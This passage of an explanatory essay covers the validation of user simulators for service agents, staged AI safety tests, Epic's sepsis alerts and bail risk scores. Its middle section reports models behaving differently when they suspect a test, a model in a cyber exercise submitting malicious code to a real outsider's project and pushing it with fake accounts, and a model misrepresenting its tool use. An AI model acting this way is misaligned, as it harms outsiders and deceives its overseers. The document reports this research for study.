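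Simulators are supposed to give information only when the agent asks for it. In one conversation with a telephone company, the simulator opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent no longer had to find out who was calling, which the task was partly meant to test, but it could still reach the correct final state and earn full reward. Among successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average when the simulator disclosed information too early. On the telephone tasks, the agent earned the same reward (.947) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as simulators, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 74%.

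Sierra had designed the telephone tasks to make simulators more reliable. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the simulated customer a mock phone with tools, so that the customer's reports could depend on the phone's actual state. They found simulator errors in 16% of telephone conversations, compared with 40% in retail. But Jain and Sandhu describe a simulator that claimed to be turning off airplane mode without using the tool to do so, in a conversation that still earned full reward.

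Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that following instructions is not the same as resembling people. A real caller, for instance, might well begin by giving a phone number. Their LLM judge also missed some failures, finding nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telephone conversations in which the simulator skipped a required action.

### The case for keeping simulators

Zhou and colleagues value simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many models, and do not want to replace them with tests that use only people. Repetition matters because an agent may handle a request correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a person cannot have the same conversation repeatedly as though it were new. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but had only about a 25% chance of solving a task on all eight attempts.

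Simulators, like generated questions, might rank agents correctly even when the scores they produce are wrong. Neither study that used real people on τ-bench can test this, because each gave its participants only one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a different kind of work in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, where agents make apps, games and documents for users. They ranked nine agents by the reactions of real users, then by the reactions of simulated users. For the best of six simulators, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.67, which corresponds to agreement on 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. That level of agreement is useful for discarding weak agents, but less useful for choosing between two close competitors. An LLM judge classified the reactions used in both rankings, so any bias in the judge could affect how closely they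 agree.

### Checking a simulator against people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. A developer who wants to rely on a ranking needs people to try several of the agents, including closely ranked ones, to check whether the order holds.

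The comparison should show success at each level of difficulty and for each important group of customers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. To avoid the selection effect in the 18-task study, developers should sort tasks by difficulty using separate runs from those they compare with people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, they would need about 160 independent conversations with people and as many with the simulator. If they use some human conversations to improve the simulator, they should test it on others.

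A simulator that sounds human may still give misleading results. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained a small model on real support chats from a telecommunications company, and volunteers struggled to tell its conversations from real ones. However, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that the simulators that most resembled people did not always best reproduce the agent's successes and failures with real people.

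The checks also need testing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built ten faults into simulators, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught five or six of the faults, and the behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* caught none. Their own checks caught all ten, but the same team chose the faults, which weakens this evidence.

Even a careful comparison with role-players cannot show whether a simulator makes decisions as customers do, because role-players follow a script that sets what they want. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead used real sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of each chat and compared its next message with the customer's. Among customers who did not end up buying, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones.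 Developers of a sales agent therefore need to check their simulator against real customers, and only a randomised live test can show whether the agent increases sales.

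## Safety tests of language models in staged scenarios

Safety testers also use simulation, but to find out whether a language model would do serious harm. In a staged scenario, they give the model a task, an invented setting and a chance to misbehave, for instance by cheating or attacking an outsider. They use the rate of misbehaviour as evidence about how the model will behave after release. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, much as they simulate customers in tests of service agents, so no attack could reach a real target.

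A staged test may support the claim that a model can do something, or the further claim that it will do it in use. AISI considers it much harder to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance than to establish what it can do. The rate of misbehaviour in use is

R = Σ qₛ × mₛ

where qₛ is the share of uses in which situation s arises, and mₛ is the chance that the model misbehaves in that situation. A staged test can estimate m for the situations its authors invented, provided the model acts in the test as it would in use. Like any synthetic test, it gives no information about q.

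### Evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents using tools than in chats.

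In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed each transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they counted "metagaming", reasoning about how the model's overseers will check its work.

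| Source of transcripts | Fresh copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming a task's scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of coding skill | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The fresh copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its answers show what the model could work out when prompted, while the chain of thought shows only what the model wrote down. Neither measure establishes that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour.

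Where awareness does change behaviour, the measured rate of misconduct may be too low, because a model that suspects a test of its conduct behaves better than it would in use, or too high, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated does things that it would not do to real people.

### The July 2026 incident and its replays

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could break into simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press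 for the code to be accepted. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should prevent the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They started from the model's summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns in some replays, and in others asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

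Adding facts about the victim changed Mythos 5's answers but did not stop it from attacking. With about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, yet with all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. The replays may understate how well a prohibition works, because this one was in the model's summary of its own work, and users normally set such limits in their instructions.

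Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all those they observed supported the answer "simulated". For instance, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect, and the replays were simulations, which may have affected the model's behaviour. Even so, the model's answers did not match its actions, which suggests that asking a model what is acceptable may not predict what it will do.

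Five other models (Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

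### Lower rates in newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by permitted means. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason it gave when it did not, and how often it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results.

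| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Called tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
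| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

These rates do not predict behavior in ordinary use, because the researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and built the scenarios to resemble the incident. GPT-5.5 scored 0%, but its stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier.

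The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret because the models may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while its successors raised it much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that this recognition made the models cautious.

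GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate how often it would attack in real use, because the model usually said, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. The result still matters, since the attacks broke the rules of the exercise. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real can also do harm if it mistakes real use for a simulation, and models sometimes say in real use that they are in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models.

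### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can reduce evaluation awareness by drawing test situations from real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. An LLM judge graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden content to deceiving users about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

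A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these tests as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it classified that way. A random sample of conversations also contains each situation about as often as it occurs in use, so it provides an estimate of q, which a staged test does not.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at its rates of misbehaviour in live use, and analysed earlier releases retrospectively. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. In the 13 forbidden-content cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were correct about the direction of change 12 times. OpenAI's existing tests, which used prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, were correct seven times.

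However, for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would remain as common as it had been with the previous model worked about as well. The new method was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It had a clearer advantage among the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, and was more accurate in eight of them. Forecasts are most useful in such cases, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

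The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the live service, a problem similar to the one the kidney model had with image formats. If the test software had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

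The method also misses anything that past conversations do not contain, such as new uses people find for a more capable model. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. It tested only one reply at a time, so it might miss misbehaviour that develops over several turns. The graders partly rely on the model's written reasoning, so they may not detect deception that does not appear there.

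Software agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools, using the original records and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A second model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the researchers simulated the same agent that had produced the original records, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

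Outside evaluators generally cannot run the most accurate version of these tests because, as OpenAI explains, companies usually cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so the public chats still gave a rough guide.

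### Rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a certain failure in each use, independently of other uses. The chance that 1,000 test runs contain no failures is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten million uses would produce an average of 100 failures. A tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A test of 1,000 runs with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is far above 1 in 100,000.

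Staging can make a rare failure easy to find. Suppose a model fails only in one situation, which arises in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and it fails there one time in ten. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but 1,000 staged runs of that situation would produce about 100 failures. They would produce just as many if the situation arose only once in ten million uses, which would make the overall rate 1 in 100 million. To estimate the failure rate in live use, a tester must therefore find out separately how often the situation arises.

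Staged tests can still be useful because developers can often act without knowing how frequently a failure would occur in live use. If a failure would be serious and is easy to prevent, knowing that it can happen may be enough. AISI did not know to what extent Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional scenario. But in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, it said that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

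## Sepsis alerts in hospital records and in live use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. If the score passes a threshold set by the hospital, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment. Because hundreds of hospitals use the model, researchers have been able to compare the developer's results with scores from silent runs and from live use.

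### The first model

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. The AUC was 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model also missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

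In a statement to TechTarget, Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model and had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might have missed, all of whom had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. But the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each of those patients.

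Other hospitals also found lower scores than Epic had. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 results and estimated an AUC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nine of the results come from one network of hospitals and the other two from overlapping periods at Michigan, so the evidence is narrower than the number of results suggests. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, within the network, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

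### What the developer's score measured

Differences between hospitals are only part of the explanation. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later hospital study that supports this explanation. That study also identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

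Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor already suspected an infection and still count as a correct prediction of sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's performance depended on such late predictions in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and discarded the later scores in two steps.

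| Scores counted | AUC | Correct alarms | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians were acting. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. Before the order, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance.

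Earlier scores are also based on less information, which would hurt any model. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, only information such as vital signs, nurses' assessments and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for version 1. The lack of early information therefore probably explains much of version 1's decline, and reliance on clinicians' actions probably explains some of the rest. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of antibiotic orders, because the two models differed in other ways.

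### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a more flexible type of model and that hospitals can retrain on their own records. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, known as Sepsis-3. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers working from records usually infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes.

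The largest test of version 2 used scores from live operation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own patients. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of the encounters. The researchers evaluated the model per encounter, by checking whether the score ever passed the threshold before sepsis began. They also evaluated it per prediction, treating each score, calculated every 15 minutes, as a separate forecast and checking whether sepsis followed within a fixed time.

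| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC per prediction, next 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Correct alarms per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Correct alarms per prediction, next 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Correct alarms per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
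| Sepsis cases excluded in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Measured per encounter, the live AUC was within that range in Oregon, a point below it at Michigan and above it at the other two sites. In this case Epic's results carried over to live use, probably partly because the model was tuned locally and Epic and the researchers used the same definition of sepsis.

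Most patients who triggered an alarm never developed sepsis, and a nurse who responded to every score above the threshold would have made 21 to 35 assessments for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The share of correct alarms is lower when counted by score than by patient, because even patients who develop sepsis have many scores that are not followed by its onset within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

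To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or raise far more alarms. Wong and colleagues also set each threshold after the outcomes were known, whereas a hospital starting to use the model has to choose one from past records.

The 60% also leaves out some cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count result is available, because early scores vary too much. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the share caught falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan, and to 54% at Emory.

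Version 2 is better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But comparing version 2 with the AUC of 0.63 from the 2021 study overstates the improvement, because that study covered only admitted patients, while the 2026 study also included people who went home from the emergency department. When Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England, its AUC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. In about two thirds of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and telling those patients from septic ones is easier than finding sepsis on a ward.

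### One result per patient or one per prediction

Calculating an AUC per patient requires one score for each patient, and researchers usually take the highest. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined how this choice affects the AUC. They used 31,951 encounters from a silent run of version 2 at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, which had not tuned the model. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, which gave an AUC of 0.86.

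They then evaluated the predictions as staff would receive them. At each hour after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, so the number of false alarms for each correct one rose from about 6 to 24.

The table uses an invented patient to show how the two methods treat the same scores. She develops sepsis 20 hours after admission, and the alarm threshold is 25. For brevity, the table gives a score every three hours.

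| Hours after admission | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 12 | 10 | 27 | 16 | 31 |
| Alarm | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sepsis within 8 hours | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The per-patient method, applied in hindsight from hour 20, counts a success based on the score of 31. It excludes the alarm at hour 11, which came too early to count, and the reassuring score of 16 at hour 14, six hours before sepsis. The per-prediction method counts one correct alarm, one false alarm and one miss. A doctor at hour 14 has only the score of 16 and cannot know that a 31 will follow.

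Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after staff dismiss it. If the hospital mutes this patient's alert for eight hours after hour 11, the correct alarm at hour 17 does not sound. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting, the average AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Muting did not change the model's scores, so a hospital could lose most of an alert's value through a setting that tests of the model alone would not cover.

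Taking each patient's highest score can also make the model look better than it is, because patients stay for different lengths of time. Suppose a score is random noise and passes the threshold 3% of the time. Over a full eight hours before sepsis, a patient has 32 scores, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97³² ≈ 62%. A patient without sepsis who leaves after 4.7 hours, the median at Tufts, has about 19 scores and a chance of 1 − 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 44%, so the useless score appears to distinguish the two patients. The effect is smaller with real scores, which change slowly, and it reverses for patients without sepsis who stay for days.

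The 0.62 depends partly on how performance was measured. An eight-hour limit counts an alarm nine hours before sepsis as false, though such an alarm might be useful on a ward. Other per-prediction results for version 2 are much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85 in the four-system study and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Local tuning may explain part of the gap, but the way scores were compared may explain more. Those studies pooled scores from all hours, while Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour after admission. Sepsis mostly begins soon after arrival, when scores also tend to be high, so pooling can raise a model's result because its scores reflect how recently patients arrived.

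### Whether the alert comes before the doctor's suspicion

A correct alert can still come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 of the model in live use during 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Of all alerts, 31.4% were for patients who had sepsis at any point in the encounter, but only 7.6% came in the six hours before sepsis began.

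Doctors may already suspect sepsis when an alert arrives, even if it arrives before the recorded onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2's median warning before onset was shorter than that at Emory (1.9 hours) and MetroHealth (4.2 hours), but longer at Michigan (7.3 hours) and in Oregon (10.3 hours). However, clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a written case than they would on a busy ward.

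The better test is therefore how well a model ranks patients using only the scores it gave before clinicians acted. Version 2 does much better than version 1 on this test.

| Model and study | AUC before sepsis onset | AUC before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Kamran and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Version 2, Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.75 (before the first lactate order) |

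In the four-system study, among the cases the model caught, the median warning time before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell by 14 points when they removed the scores that followed lactate orders. They found no loss when they removed the scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics, but this is a weaker test because they had used the culture or antibiotics to date the onset of Sepsis-3. Version 2 can apparently detect some sepsis before doctors act, but how much is uncertain, and the time of an order shows only when a doctor acted, not when the doctor first suspected sepsis.

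### When treatment changes the label

When staff respond to an alert, they change the records that researchers later use to judge it. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes. The model flags 240 patients, including 60 of those 100. If nobody responds, the records will show that it caught 60% of cases and that 25% of its alerts were correct. Now suppose that staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 20 of them. The records will show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Because those 20 cases were prevented, the model will appear to have caught only 50% of cases, with 17% of its alerts correct.

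Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 label depends on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders makes a flagged patient more likely to count as septic. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. It may also have favoured version 2 over version 1, because staff did not see version 1's scores during the study. The researchers note that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and that all four systems had already been using version 1 alerts. The steady rates are only modest reassurance, because the alerts could have prevented some cases while causing a similar number of extra patients to be labelled septic.

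Silent runs avoid both problems. The two silent runs had per-encounter AUCs of 0.86 and 0.89, which are within the range from live use, so there is no sign of a large distortion, although the hospitals were different. But even a silent run records only the sepsis that develops despite ordinary care. If the model flags a patient and a doctor independently treats them in time to prevent sepsis, the flag counts as a false alarm.

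### Accuracy and patients' outcomes

None of these studies of version 2 measured whether it improved patients' outcomes. The best evidence of benefit from an Epic alert comes from a randomised trial that MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran before version 2 existed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, gives the results for 598 emergency patients with sepsis. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours under standard care. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days in the standard-care group.

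MetroHealth credits the early warning system for these results, but a pharmacist also received an automatic notice, and the trial did not measure the two effects separately. Days alive and out of hospital combines survival with length of stay, so the gain does not by itself show that fewer patients died. Still, the trial suggests that a model with many false alarms can help if someone is ready to act on its alerts.

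A more accurate model does not necessarily help more. The same review describes a Thai hospital's trial of an alert with an AUC of 0.93. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Staff were already quick, so the alert had little room to improve the wait. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes another trial, in which sites switched on an alert for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, in random order. Clinicians gave early treatment to 39.0% of patients with the alert and 38.9% without it, and the alert had no material effect on the time to antibiotics or on how many patients went into shock.

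Studies without random assignment have reported larger benefits. One hospital found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after it introduced an alert based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified sepsis from billing codes and that a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die one year, and the next year the hospital also records 50 milder cases with 2 deaths, mortality falls from 20% to about 15% even though no additional patients were saved. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool*, a before-and-after study of a different warning score, shows a related problem. After the hospital adopted the score, more patients received antibiotics within an hour, but the difference disappeared once the researchers compared similar patients from the two periods, and 28-day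 mortality did not differ.

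## Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody observed

Early treatment can change the label that researchers later use to judge a sepsis alert, but a bail decision can remove the label altogether. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial, and on what terms. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. To check the score against past cases, researchers need to know how each defendant behaved after release, but nobody knows what those who stayed in jail would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

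Past records can test an algorithm that is stricter than the judge, but not one that would release people whom the judge jailed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed what happened when loan officers approved applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, but no such records existed for applicants whom the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved.

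### A range instead of a failure rate

Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them (15%) fail to appear in court. An algorithm would also release 600 people, but not the same ones.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 450 people, 45 failed to appear | 150 people, 45 failed to appear |
| Judge jailed | 150 people, outcomes unknown | 250 people, outcomes unknown |

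The algorithm's failure rate is 45/600, or 7.5%, if all 150 people in the lower left cell would have come to court, and 195/600, or 32.5%, if none of them would have. The same records are therefore consistent with an algorithm that halves the judge's failure rate and with one that more than doubles it. The algorithm's failure rate is lower than the judge's only if fewer than 45 of the 150 would have failed to appear.

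Assuming that the 150 would have behaved like the 450 puts the algorithm's failure rate at 10%, but the judge may have jailed the 150 for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made during the hearing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information produces misleading evaluations. Importance weighting, which counts some released defendants more heavily so that the group resembles those in jail, does not correct for the missing information. It also requires every kind of defendant to have some chance of release, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may be ineligible for bail. That paper proposes filling in the missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, on the assumption that they are right.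 If the judges share a mistake, the filled-in outcomes will repeat it.

More recent work has not removed the need for such assumptions. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when judges see information that the algorithm lacks, researchers can generally obtain only a range of possible values. To get a single figure, they must assume that the recorded facts account for who was released and that defendants of every recorded kind had a real chance of release.

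### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more people than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences to narrow the range. If a court assigns cases to judges by chance, each judge sees similar defendants on average, so a lenient judge's records can supply outcomes that a strict judge's records lack. Suppose a lenient judge in the same court releases 800 of another 1,000 defendants. These include 560 of the 600 whom the algorithm would release, and 56 of the 560 fail to appear. Only 40 outcomes are now missing, so the algorithm's failure rate must lie between 9.3% and 16%.

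Lakkaraju and colleagues also proposed a method called contraction, which gives a single figure. The researcher takes the 800 people the lenient judge released, ranks them by predicted risk and removes the riskiest 200. The remaining 600 all have known outcomes. If 63 of them failed to appear, the model's failure rate is 10.5%, compared with the strict judge's 15% at the same release rate.

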